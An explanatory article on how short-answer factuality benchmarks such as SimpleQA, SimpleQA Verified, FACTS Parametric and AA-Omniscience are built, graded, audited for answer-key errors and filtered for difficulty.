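# Short-answer factuality benchmarks built for automatic grading

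## What these benchmarks measure and why they use short answers

A short-answer factuality benchmark is a set of factual questions, each with one checkable answer, that researchers use to measure how often a language model answers correctly. A second language model grades the responses. The best-known example is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the benchmark, which has 4,326 questions. One of them is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The answer is Michio Sugeno.

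### The basic terms

A model's statement is factual if it is true of the world. Short-form factuality is the accuracy of a brief answer to a single question, such as who won a prize in 2010, while long-form factuality covers the many claims in a longer response, such as a biography of the winner.

"Hallucination" is a looser term. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) applied it both to false outputs and to answers that no evidence supports. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) used it for plausible but incorrect statements that a model produces when it could have admitted uncertainty. The taxonomy in *HalluLens* (2025) separates hallucination from factuality and judges hallucination against the model's training data or the text in its prompt. If a widely copied web page named the wrong winner of the 2010 award, a model that was trained on the page and repeated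 it would make a factual error but, under this taxonomy, would not have hallucinated. Factuality has to be judged against an outside authority on what is true, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) concludes from the same debate. In SimpleQA that authority is the reference answer, which the benchmark stores as correct, so a response that contradicts "Michio Sugeno" counts as wrong whatever caused the mistake.

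The Rosenblatt question tests different abilities depending on whether the model can use a search engine. With one, the model only has to find and read a page about the award. Without one, it must remember the name from its training text. Researchers call testing without a search engine closed-book testing. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, compared it to an exam that requires students to memorise the material beforehand. The facts a model can recall this way are called its parametric knowledge, named after the parameters, or weights, that training adjusts.

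Parametric knowledge is a fairly separate skill from staying faithful to a supplied document. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested the same models on closed-book questions and on long responses based on a document. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% on the closed-book questions and 36.2% on the document test, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 62.1%. The tasks and judges differ, so the size of the gaps means little, but the ranking of the two models reverses. Someone choosing between them on closed-book results alone would be misled about how they handle documents.

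The automatic grader is a language model prompted to grade a response, given the question and the reference answer. In SimpleQA, if the reference answer is "Michio Sugeno", the response "It was Michio Sugeno" is graded "correct", another researcher's name is graded "incorrect", and "I don't know" is graded "not attempted". Abstentions like "I don't know" have their own grade because, as Kalai and colleagues argue, most evaluations reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, which pushes developers towards models that guess. Abstention rates vary widely between models. When Wei and colleagues first ran SimpleQA, Claude 3 Haiku abstained on 75.3% of the questions and GPT-4o on 1.0%.

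### What it takes to check a long response

Most people ask language models for explanations, summaries and reports, but testing factuality on such responses is laborious because each one contains many claims to check. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three commercial systems for short biographies of 183 people. The responses averaged between 111 and 155 words and made between 26 and 41 separate factual claims.

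Annotators first had to split each biography into atomic facts, short sentences that each carry one piece of information. They could not judge whole sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. A second group of annotators then discarded irrelevant facts and checked the rest against English Wikipedia. At $4 per biography, checking 6,500 biographies from 13 further models would have cost $26,000, and each new model would have needed its own annotation.

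Biographies are also close to the best case for checking individual claims. Min and colleagues picked them because claims about a person's life are specific and seldom debatable, and because Wikipedia covers people reasonably well. Two annotators independently checked a sample and agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system. Agreement is much lower where claims are vaguer. In *NewsBench* (2026), domain experts judged individual claims in AI answers about the news, and their agreement coefficient was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and competent people can disagree about whether the same evidence amounts to "most".

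Specialist reports are even harder to check. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied the long research reports that search-equipped models now write. A report may contain hundreds of claims, and a single claim can take hours to verify. PhD-level specialists chose reports in their own fields and checked claims from them, with claims whose answers were already known hidden among the rest. The specialists labelled 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of these claims contained a planted error, so the figure largely reflects how often experts catch mistakes in text that reads well. The specialists did much better when they reviewed someone else's evidence. AI verifiers challenged the existing labels and the experts settled the disputes, and after four rounds accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. Long text can therefore be labelled reliably, but the procedure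 is elaborate.

Software can do much of the checking. Min and colleagues built an automatic version of their method whose estimates came within 2% of the human scores, though individual mistakes can cancel out in these averages. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) makes a stricter, fact-by-fact comparison with annotators who could search the whole internet. The automatic FActScore matched the annotators' verdicts on 70% of facts. SAFE, a checker that runs five web searches per fact, matched them on 84%, but took about 28 minutes and cost $0.49 for one response. The same paper introduces a third checker that outperforms SAFE with only one search per fact, so the cost is falling. Some material is still hard to check automatically. On the research reports that Huang and colleagues collected, SAFE's accuracy was 27.5 points below that of their own verification agent.

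Long-form scores have another problem that cheaper checking would not fix. A score such as FActScore is the share of a response's claims that a trusted source supports, and the number of claims varies from model to model. A model that writes three safe sentences can therefore outscore one that writes a full and mostly accurate page. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures precision (how much of what the model wrote is supported) but not recall (how much of what it should have written is there).

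### Reducing the test to one fact

When a question asks for a single fact, most of the work of checking the answer is done before any model responds. The question specifies which claim to check, so the answer doesn't have to be split into separate claims. The people who build the benchmark look up the correct answer once, such as who won an award in 2010, and use it to grade every model.

The grader only has to compare two short strings. For this question, it might have to decide whether "Michio Sugeno" and "Professor Sugeno" refer to the same person. It needs no information about the award and does not need to search, so a general-purpose language model can do the grading. The comparison is not much harder when the model under test is stronger than the grader and can answer many questions that the grader cannot.

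Each of Cheng and colleagues' closed-book questions targets one fact and has a short entity as its answer, such as a name, a number or a specific term. They excluded yes-or-no questions because a model can guess the answer, and questions with long answers because those complicate answer matching. Wei and colleagues set similar conditions, including that the answer must not change over time.

Because every model gets the same 4,326 questions, a terse model gains no advantage by making fewer claims, and its abstentions are visible. The list is also long enough to distinguish models whose scores differ by several percentage points. For a score near 40%, simple sampling theory gives a margin of error of about ±1.5 points at 95% confidence.

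Short answers cannot show how accuracy changes over the course of a longer response. Min and colleagues found that claims near the end of the biographies they checked were markedly less accurate than claims near the start. They suggest that early statements, such as nationality and profession, are common in training text, and that one error tends to lead to others later in the response. They concluded in 2023, before SimpleQA existed, that short answers alone may not be an adequate test of factual precision.

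### TriviaQA and Natural Questions

The question format is older than the current benchmarks, whose two main predecessors were originally designed to test other abilities. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) collected about 95,000 questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. A typical question asks which acclaimed 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War (*The Guns of Navarone*). The dataset was designed to test reading comprehension, so each question came with an average of six documents from the web and Wikipedia, in which a system had to find the answer. The paper's best baseline scored 40%, compared with about 80% for a person.

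Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) built *Natural Questions* from anonymised queries to Google's search engine because they wanted questions that people ask to learn the answer, unlike trivia questions, which enthusiasts write to entertain each other. An annotator saw each query beside a Wikipedia page from the top five search results. The annotator then marked a long answer, usually a paragraph, and a short answer of one or more entities, or recorded that the page contained neither. The collection has 307,373 training examples and 15,672 for development and testing.

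Roberts and colleagues turned TriviaQA and Natural Questions into closed-book tests by fine-tuning T5, a Google language model, to answer from the question alone, without the documents. On TriviaQA's test set, the 220-million-parameter version scored 29.1% and the 11-billion-parameter version 50.1%; on Natural Questions, they scored 25.9% and 32.6%. Extra training on Wikipedia sentences with names and dates blanked out raised the larger model's scores to 60.5% on TriviaQA and 34.8% on Natural Questions. Larger models seemed to store more facts, and these question sets could measure how many.

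OpenAI's researchers then dropped the fine-tuning as well. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), they gave GPT-3 only a few sample questions in its prompt, and it answered 29.9% of Natural Questions correctly. It scored 68.0% on TriviaQA with one sample question, according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on DeepMind's Gopher model. By then, closed-book question answering was an accepted way to estimate how much factual knowledge a model's weights hold.

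Four years after GPT-3, Wei and colleagues called both sets saturated, meaning that the leading models score too close to the achievable maximum for the tests to distinguish them. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) made the same judgement in *SimpleQA Verified*. The questions must be part of the reason. Quiz writers and Google users mostly ask about things that many texts mention, and in a sample of 200 TriviaQA answers, nearly 93% were titles of Wikipedia articles. A model trained on enough of the web will have seen most of these things repeatedly.

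The highest achievable score was also below 100%. Roberts and colleagues read 150 of T5's responses to Natural Questions that exact string matching had marked wrong, and found that only 62% were actually wrong. In the other cases, the model had phrased the answer differently, had given a valid answer missing from the key, or had been asked a question that nobody could answer without knowing when it was asked. As strong models make fewer genuine errors, these flaws account for more of the difference between their scores. The benchmark is still useful for comparing small models. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that closed-book accuracy on Natural Questions rises steadily with size among nanochat models, a family of small language models.

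### SimpleQA and its successors

OpenAI published SimpleQA on 30 October 2024 to restore the difficulty that older benchmarks had lost. It aimed for a correct answer key, a wide range of topics, questions hard enough for frontier models, and a test that researchers could run quickly and cheaply. GPT-4o, then one of its leading models, answered fewer than 40% of the questions correctly. Wei and colleagues also wanted to test whether models "know what they know", which the older sets had not done. In their view, an ideal model would answer as many questions as it could and abstain on the rest.

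They wrote that limiting the test to short questions made factuality much easier to measure, but left open whether a model that improves on such questions also improves in long responses. They named this as the benchmark's main limitation and offered no evidence either way.

That did not slow SimpleQA's adoption, and Haas and colleagues say it quickly became an industry standard. Their SimpleQA Verified, from Google DeepMind and Google Research, is a cleaned and rebalanced selection of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) of the evaluation company Artificial Analysis introduced a benchmark of the same name. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and subtracts points for wrong answers. FACTS Parametric, the closed-book part of the FACTS Leaderboard, has 2,104 questions that reflect what many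 users want to know and can be answered from Wikipedia.

All of these benchmarks leave out most of what people use language models for so that grading can be cheap and supposedly reliable. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the answer keys and the graders are right, and on whether a model that can name the winner of the 2010 Rosenblatt Award is any more likely to get the facts right in a page about him.

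## Writing and checking questions with a single answer

A question with more than one correct answer can be unsuitable for automatic grading. Asked where Barack and Michelle Obama met, one model might answer Chicago and another the law firm Sidley & Austin. Both are right, but a grader given only "Chicago" as the reference answer may well mark the second model wrong. SimpleQA's writers had to word every question so that only one answer was correct, and OpenAI then had other people check whether the questions met this requirement.

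### SimpleQA's writing rules

OpenAI hired human annotators, whom it calls AI trainers, to browse the web and write short questions with answers. Each question had to make clear what kind of answer was expected. In an example from Wei and colleagues, trainers could not ask "where" the Obamas met and had to ask "which city" or "which company". Similarly, "when" had to become "what year" or "what date". The finished questions can sound fussy. In one, the trainer asked whom Bernard Comrie, a British linguist, married in 1985, and specified that the answer must include both her names (Akiko Kumahira). Another requires the day, month and year in which the American recording industry's trade body certified Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* gold (October 23, 2018).

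The answer also had to stay the same over time. "Who is Meredith's partner in Grey's Anatomy" breaks this rule because a new season of the show could give her a new partner. Adding "in Season 13" keeps the answer from changing. Questions about sport, films and video games typically needed a similar detail. A question about an active footballer's goals, for example, would need to specify a season or match. The trainers could not add "as of 2023" instead, because Wei and colleagues thought that would make the dataset contrived.

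Trainers also had to link to a web page that supported the answer. Each question had to be answerable as of 31 December 2023, so that any model with training data through the end of 2023 could have seen the answer. Finally, the trainers tried each question on four OpenAI models and kept it only if at least one answered incorrectly.

### How OpenAI checked the answers

While the trainers were writing, OpenAI used ChatGPT to screen their questions for problems such as a missing unit, an answer that could change, or more than one possible answer. Flagged questions went back to the trainers for revision. ChatGPT also tidied the grammar and punctuation.

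For the main check, a second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. This trainer also said whether the question had a single, indisputable answer and whether that answer would stay the same over time. OpenAI dropped the question if the second trainer said no on either point, or if ChatGPT judged that the two trainers' answers did not match. Wei and colleagues do not report how many questions each check removed.

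Having a second trainer answer a question without seeing the first trainer's answer is a good way to find ambiguity. If the second trainer already had the answer "Chicago", they would find plenty of pages that confirm it and might never think of the law firm. Working from the question alone, they might answer "Sidley & Austin", and the mismatch would expose the ambiguity. The method fails when both trainers make the same assumption about what the question means or rely on the same mistaken page.

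To avoid relying on a single page, OpenAI required each question to have sources from at least two web domains. Each question had two to four sources, one from the first trainer and up to three from the second. Sources on different domains may not be independent, because many websites copy from Wikipedia, which was a source for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. Haas and colleagues later found that some links were invalid or irrelevant, such as one to an NFT (a digital collectible), so a question could meet the two-domain requirement with a link that did not support the answer.

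### What the audit found

Once the dataset was complete, OpenAI drew 1,000 questions at random and had a third trainer answer them. ChatGPT compared the third trainer's answers with the reference answers and marked 56 as wrong. Wei and colleagues then examined all 56 by hand:

- In 15 cases the grader had made a mistake and the trainer's answer was correct.
- In 7 cases the trainer had not answered fully, for example by giving only the year when the question asked for the month and year.
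- In 6 cases the trainer's answer contradicted the source that the trainer had cited, for example because of a misreading.
- The other 28 cases revealed real faults in the data.

Those 28 cases are 2.8% of the sample, so Wei and colleagues estimate SimpleQA's error rate at around 3%. Across the whole dataset, 2.8% would be about 121 questions with label errors, meaning that the reference answer is wrong, incomplete or only one of several defensible answers. Even a model that answered every question correctly would lose marks on some of them.

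Wei and colleagues describe three common faults in questions. Some were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying distance. Others had answers on which reputable sources disagreed. For example, history.com and Wikipedia disagree about when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve. Still others had more than one correct answer. One asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition, a fair in Vancouver, but the car was there in both 2014 and 2015.

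These faults need different repairs. Adding the word "driving" fixes the distance question. The Rolls-Royce question could ask for the first of the two years, or the key could list both. The Nixon question is harder to fix because someone would have to find out which date is right, perhaps from naval records. If they can't, the only safe course is to drop the question.

It can be hard to tell whether an answer is wrong or a question is ambiguous. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used language models to flag items that might be mislabeled or ambiguous in datasets for testing fact verifiers, which are models that judge whether a statement is true. The researchers then reviewed the flagged items by hand. Their agreement rate was only 52.4%, and they treated the remaining items as potentially ambiguous. *AutoVerifier* (2026), which studies automatic answer checking, sorts disputed grades into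 checker mistakes, ambiguous or underspecified references, multiple valid answers and likely errors in the reference. These categories are close to those in OpenAI's audit, but the low agreement in *Verifying the Verifiers* suggests that two careful people may sort the same case differently.

The 3% estimate is probably too low. Wei and colleagues note that it assumes the grader never accepted a wrong answer from the third trainer. The audit also could not detect a fault unless the third trainer reached a different answer because of it. Suppose each trainer who researched the Rolls-Royce was equally likely to find 2014 or 2015. The third trainer would match the year the first two had agreed on half the time, and the audit would miss the fault. If one year were much easier to find than the other, the audit would nearly always miss it.

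The audit also shows that blind checking flags some sound questions. Half of the 56 mismatches came from mistakes by the grader or the trainer rather than faulty questions. The second trainers presumably made similar mistakes, so OpenAI must have discarded some sound questions, which wasted work but did not introduce errors into the answer key.

### Cleaning the dataset again

Haas and colleagues made SimpleQA Verified in stages and tracked how each stage affected the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% of the final set, so its F-score there is almost the same as its accuracy on all questions.

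| Stage | Questions removed | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | – | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Keep one question per source page | 1,231 | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove questions with similar meanings | 224 | 2,871 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 207 | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Respect publishers' restrictions on AI use | 809 | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance answer types and topics | 637 | 1,218 | 54.0% |
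| Reconcile sources, non-numeric answers | 101 | 1,117 | 56.1% |
| Reconcile sources, numeric answers | 44 | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Add acceptable ranges to numeric answers | 0 | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Remove questions that leading models all solve | 73 | 1,000 | 55.6% |

Half of the 3,326 removals were for redundancy. Haas and colleagues first removed questions until no two shared a source page. They then compared the remaining questions using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, and removed those that were too similar to another question. Finally, they compared the words in the questions, giving more weight to rare ones, and reviewed the closest matches by hand.

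The largest cluster contained 119 questions, or 2.7% of SimpleQA, about when Colombian municipalities were founded, such as Motavita (1816) and Turbo (1840). Smaller clusters covered the codes of regional transport offices in India and the episodes of *South Park* in which particular things happen. Haas and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's incentives led individual trainers to write many similar questions, but they could not confirm this because OpenAI did not publish which trainer wrote which question. A trainer who found a type of fact that models get wrong could write dozens of acceptable questions by changing the name of the town.

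OpenAI could not catch this problem because it checked each question separately. Each municipality question may have a single, stable, well-sourced answer, but together the questions give one obscure subject a lot of weight. A model that had learned a good list of Colombian municipalities could gain up to 2.7 percentage points. Clusters also make scores less precise than the same number of unrelated questions would, since a model that knows one answer in a cluster is more likely to know the others.

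Haas and colleagues next removed all 809 questions whose source pages belonged to publishers that had used a robots.txt file to restrict Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. Website owners can use this file to limit how AI companies use their pages. The researchers then balanced the set so that dates and names of people, which together made up more than half of SimpleQA's answers, no longer dominated it.

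Gemini 2.5 Pro's score stayed between 54.0% and 55.1% through these steps, until the researchers began to work on the answers themselves. This does not prove that the duplicates were harmless, because at most of these steps Haas and colleagues preferred to keep questions that three leading models had failed. That preference would have lowered the score and could have hidden an effect that raised it.

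Correcting the answer key had a clearer effect. Reconciling the sources and allowing a range for numeric answers raised the score from 54.0% to 58.4%. Haas and colleagues then removed 73 questions that the leading models all answered correctly, to leave more room for improvement, and the score fell to 55.6%. This is close to the original 55.1%, so the overall score doesn't reflect how much the benchmark changed.

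Haas and colleagues also made repairs that left the number of questions unchanged, such as fixing or removing bad links. They found reference answers that gave a full date when the question asked only for a month and year, or too little detail when the question asked for a full date. The finished set is cleaner but less precise for comparing models, because it has 1,000 questions instead of the original 4,326. For a score near 50%, the margin of error is about ±3 percentage points, compared with about ±1.5 for the original set.

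### Why 12% and 3% can both be right

Haas and colleagues reconciled the sources by comparing what several models found through web search with SimpleQA's original source pages. They removed non-numeric questions that were clearly ambiguous or whose sources pointed to more than one answer, and corrected the reference answer where they could. For numeric questions, an automatic grader checked whether all the sources were within 5% of SimpleQA's figure. The two steps removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 11.9%, about four times OpenAI's estimate of the error rate.

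The two figures measure different things. OpenAI counted a fault only if a third trainer, working independently, gave a different answer, while Haas and colleagues searched for sources that disagreed. If all three of OpenAI's trainers had taken Nixon's retirement date from Wikipedia, OpenAI would have found no fault, but a search for conflicting sources could still have found history.com. A question can also fail that search when its reference answer is correct and the conflicting website is wrong.

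The 1,218 questions were also no longer a random sample of SimpleQA, because Haas and colleagues had repeatedly favoured questions that leading models got wrong. A correct answer is marked wrong when the reference answer is false, so selecting for difficulty tends to keep questions with false reference answers while removing sound ones.

A rough calculation suggests that this selection cannot explain the whole gap. If 2.8% of SimpleQA's questions were faulty, there were about 121 of them. The step for publishers' restrictions removed 30% of the questions then remaining, and there is no obvious reason why it would have removed a smaller share of the faulty ones, so about 84 would be left. Even if all of those survived the other steps, they would make up only about 7% of the 1,218 questions, or just under 10% after allowing for sampling error in OpenAI's audit. The rest must come from the broader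 criterion or from faults that the audit missed.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores also suggest that many of the removed questions had defensible reference answers. The model attempted nearly every question, so the number it answered correctly can be estimated from its F-scores before and after reconciliation. These estimates imply that it matched the reference answer on at least a third of the 145 removed questions. It would seldom match a false answer, but it might match one of two or more defensible answers.

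Haas and colleagues do not report how many of the 145 questions had wrong reference answers, how many answers they corrected in the questions they kept, or the error rate of the final 1,000. The 11.9% is therefore best read as the share of questions with disputable answers in a difficult subset, and it would be a mistake to apply it to SimpleQA as a whole.

### Questions written by a model

For SimpleQA, one person wrote each question and another answered it. Jackson and colleagues automated the writing for AA-Omniscience with an agent that uses OpenAI's GPT-5. The agent writes questions from facts in sources the researchers consider authoritative, such as official software documentation. It then revises the questions and filters them for similarity, difficulty and ambiguity.

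The design rules resemble SimpleQA's. A question must have one correct answer, specify the answer's format, and include all necessary context, such as a software version. Jackson and colleagues added a rule that questions must test knowledge of the subject rather than of a particular document. They made an exception for fields such as law, where experts need to know what specific sections and provisions contain.

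One draft question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, the principle that limits liability for the distant consequences of a breach. Because many cases have addressed it, the agent narrowed the question to a case decided in 2020 by the Privy Council, a British court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries. Another draft asked what error is thrown "in the example of super.prop", which makes sense only to someone who has the page open. The revised question asks which type of JavaScript error results from using the delete operator on super.prop.

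The agent discarded questions that it could not repair. It dropped one about how much the Bingham Canyon copper mine would produce at full capacity if copper cost 70 cents per pound, because the question was too ambiguous. It dropped another about the exact date the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer would be of little use to a programmer.

Working from a source text should reduce the number of false answers, because GPT-5 can read the answer instead of recalling it. Showing that no other answer is correct is harder. A judgment can show that the Privy Council dealt with remoteness of damage in a 2020 case, but not that the court decided no other such case that year. Checking that would require a search beyond the source, and Jackson and colleagues do not describe one.

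Ambiguous questions can also pass the filters. One AA-Omniscience question is how many arteries cross the pelvic brim to enter the lesser pelvis in adult males. Some arteries are paired, one on each side of the body, and the question does not specify whether a pair counts as one or two. An anatomist may know which convention the source follows, but a model could name every artery and still give the wrong number.

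Jackson and colleagues list their reliance on GPT-5 as a limitation because the wording of the questions might favour models from the same family. Another problem is that if GPT-5 misreads a source, its mistake becomes the reference answer, and models that answer correctly lose marks. The researchers tested each question on models from many companies, and they could have used the results to find suspicious reference answers, such as those where several models gave the same different answer. They report using the tests only to make the questions hard enough. People reviewed and validated the dataset, but the researchers don't report how many questions these reviewers checked or give an estimate of the error rate.

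### Answers written by a model and checked by people

FACTS Parametric combines machine-generated answers with human checking. Cheng and colleagues first used language models to select questions with a single, short, stable answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro then searched the web and produced a provisional answer to each. The researchers kept a question only if a Wikipedia page in the search results supported that answer. They also removed any question that at least one of five other models answered correctly without searching.

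Three human annotators then checked every remaining question. They received the question, the provisional answer and a link, and were told to check the answer against the wider web, not just the linked page. They had to mark the answer as inaccurate if reliable sources contradicted it, if they found no support for it, or if sources disagreed. Under the last rule, a question like the one about Nixon's retirement should fail even if a respectable website gives the proposed date.

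The annotators also checked that each question met the design rules and found a Wikipedia page that confirmed the answer. They rejected questions that had no such page. When a simple change could fix a problem without altering what the user wanted to know, they proposed a correction, and a new annotator either finalised the corrected version or rejected it. OpenAI's second trainers had no comparable correction step.

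The main weakness is that the FACTS annotators knew the proposed answer from the start. Someone asked to confirm an answer has less reason to look for an alternative than someone who has to find the answer unaided. Huang and colleagues' specialists became more accurate when they reviewed existing labels, but the University of Washington's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* explains that they compared the original reasoning with new evidence from a challenger. The FACTS annotators had no rival answer to compare with the proposed one.

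The published examples suggest that the design rules left some room for interpretation. One question is "kevin abstract hometown", with the answer Corpus Christi, Texas. "Hometown" can mean where a person was born or where they grew up, and SimpleQA's rules would have required the writer to specify which. Another is "cristian mijares record", with the answer "59 wins, 9 losses, and 2 draws". Mijares is a boxer, so his record will change if he fights again. These questions resemble search queries much more than SimpleQA's do, which also makes them less precise.

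Cheng and colleagues do not report how often the three annotators disagreed, how they settled split verdicts or how many questions they rejected. They do report that for FACTS Search, a companion test for models that can search the web, they kept a question only if all three raters judged the answer correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years.

### Cost, scale and likely errors

None of the three teams published what its questions cost, but the amount of human work clearly differs. SimpleQA's 4,326 questions required at least 8,652 pieces of work, because each question had to be written and then answered from scratch. FACTS Parametric's 2,104 questions required at least 6,312 checks. That is three per question rather than two, but each check started from a proposed answer and a link. The checkers also saw only questions that had passed the automatic filters, so the researchers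 did not pay for three checks on questions they would later discard as too easy.

AA-Omniscience is the easiest to expand because Jackson and colleagues can add a subject by giving the agent new sources, and can replace old questions as those sources change. Hiring enough lawyers, doctors and engineers to write 6,000 specialist questions by hand would be slow and expensive. Outside checking also matters most for specialist material, since an ordinary annotator may not notice that a question about contract law has two good answers.

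Each method is prone to different mistakes. SimpleQA's trainers produced clusters of near-identical questions and could share an unstated assumption. The checkers for FACTS Parametric may have accepted a plausible answer without finding a second correct one. AA-Omniscience is the most at risk of including questions where one source supports the answer but other answers are also correct, because its paper describes no independent attempt to answer the questions.

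SimpleQA's answer key is the easiest of the three to assess from the published evidence. It is the only one with a measured error rate, and all of its questions are public, which is how Haas and colleagues could find so many problems. Cheng and colleagues released only half of FACTS Parametric, and Jackson and colleagues released only 10% of AA-Omniscience, to keep the rest out of training data. Outside researchers therefore cannot check 5,400 of AA-Omniscience's 6,000 reference answers.

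## Selecting questions that current models get wrong

The question "What is the capital of France?" would be useless for comparing models because they all answer it correctly, even though it follows almost every writing rule that these benchmarks use. It has one short answer, which can be checked in any encyclopedia. The answer is also unlikely to change, and Cheng and colleagues give it as an example of a stable fact.

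Questions that are easy to grade tend to be easy to answer. A reference answer is easiest to verify when many reliable sources state the fact and agree on it, and such facts also appear most often in a model's training text. Benchmark builders therefore have to add difficulty deliberately.

### Why the questions are obscure

Benchmark designers can make questions harder by requiring more reasoning. For FACTS Search, which allows web searches, Cheng and colleagues turned simple questions into ones that take several steps. A question about John Lennon's birthplace, for example, could become one about the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse. The answer is still short and easy to grade, but a wrong response is harder to interpret. The model may lack information about Ono's marriage or Lennon's birthplace, or it may have both facts and fail to connect them.

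A test of parametric knowledge should show whether a model has stored a particular fact, so most questions in the closed-book benchmarks ask directly about obscure facts. Haas and colleagues describe SimpleQA's questions as mostly about niche, or "tail", knowledge. A typical one asks how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride, a US college team, in the 2017–18 season (the answer is 25). An automatic classifier found that only 3.7% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified might require reasoning and 7.3% involved several steps.

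The other two benchmarks also rely on obscurity. Cheng and colleagues began with questions that interest many users, but these tend to concern popular topics, which are easier. They therefore chose the eligible questions with the least frequent topics. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer.

Asking about obscure facts keeps grading simple but makes the answer key harder to check. Haas and colleagues point out that a niche fact may appear on very few websites, which leaves an annotator with few sources to compare.

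### How each filter works

Obscure questions are not always hard for a model, so all four teams also used a difficulty filter, which selects questions based on how chosen models answer them.

As they wrote each question, SimpleQA's trainers graded responses from four OpenAI models by hand, and at least one response had to be wrong. For most of the project, all four were GPT-4 models with different release dates. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one of them with the weaker GPT-3.5, which made the questions slightly easier and allowed the benchmark to provide some information about smaller models.

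This rule is lenient in that a question could pass even when three of the four models answered it correctly. But abstentions did not count as failures, so trainers had to reject any question that all four models declined to answer. The filter thus favoured questions that lead models to give false answers over questions that lead them to abstain. This may have mattered little in practice, since GPT-4o almost never abstained.

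Haas and colleagues used three models to favor hard questions in SimpleQA Verified: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When several questions shared a source page, they kept one at random from those that all three models had missed. If there were none, they chose at random from the whole group.

Their last step cut the set from 1,073 questions to 1,000 by removing those that all the leading models answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-scores before and after the cut imply that it had answered about 70 of the 73 removed questions correctly. Those questions did little to distinguish between strong models.

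FACTS Parametric has the strictest published rule, because it removed a question if any one of its five filter models answered correctly. At that stage, an answer counted as correct if it matched a provisional answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro that people had not yet checked. Cheng and colleagues chose five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so that none of the proprietary models they planned to evaluate would influence the selection.

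Jackson and colleagues give the least detail about their filter for AA-Omniscience. They used models from many leading laboratories, but do not name the models or say how many had to get a question wrong for it to be kept.

### What a score on filtered questions means

A score on SimpleQA's filtered questions shows how well a model does on facts that were difficult for GPT-4 models in 2024. GPT-4o's score of 38.2% therefore does not mean that it gets six in ten ordinary factual questions wrong.

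The difficulty also depends on which models the researchers used to filter the questions. All five open-weight models failed every question that passed the FACTS Parametric filter, yet Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of the finished set correctly. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) took 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for judges and removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, Haiku's accuracy from the options alone was 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, still scored 51.5%. Guessing from options is not the same as recalling facts, but in both cases questions that the filtering models get wrong can be much easier for a stronger model.

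### Whether filtering treats models fairly

Wei and colleagues recognized that questions written to make OpenAI's models fail might be easy for other companies' models, so they also tested four of Anthropic's Claude models. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 28.9% of the questions correctly, fewer than GPT-4o. They concluded that SimpleQA is probably hard for frontier models generally.

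Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results rule out the possibility that SimpleQA was hard only for OpenAI's models, but they don't show whether selecting questions that GPT-4 models get wrong lowered GPT-4o's score by a few points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 35.0% of the questions and answered 44.5% of the rest correctly, while GPT-4o answered 38.0% of the questions it attempted correctly. Claude may have scored higher on this measure because it skipped questions it was unsure about, or because of how the trainers selected the questions. Researchers would also need both models' results on the rejected questions to tell these explanations apart.

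The most direct research on fairness predates these benchmarks. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) filtered four datasets with each of 18 language models and compared how the models ranked. Two of the datasets test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and two are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The filtering method, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the text and removes the examples that the classifiers usually get right.

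Filtering with stronger models lowered nearly every model's score. On MNLI, one of the sentence datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking also changed with the choice of filter model. Some of this was noise, because with most models scoring between 35% and 45%, a few answers could move a model several places.

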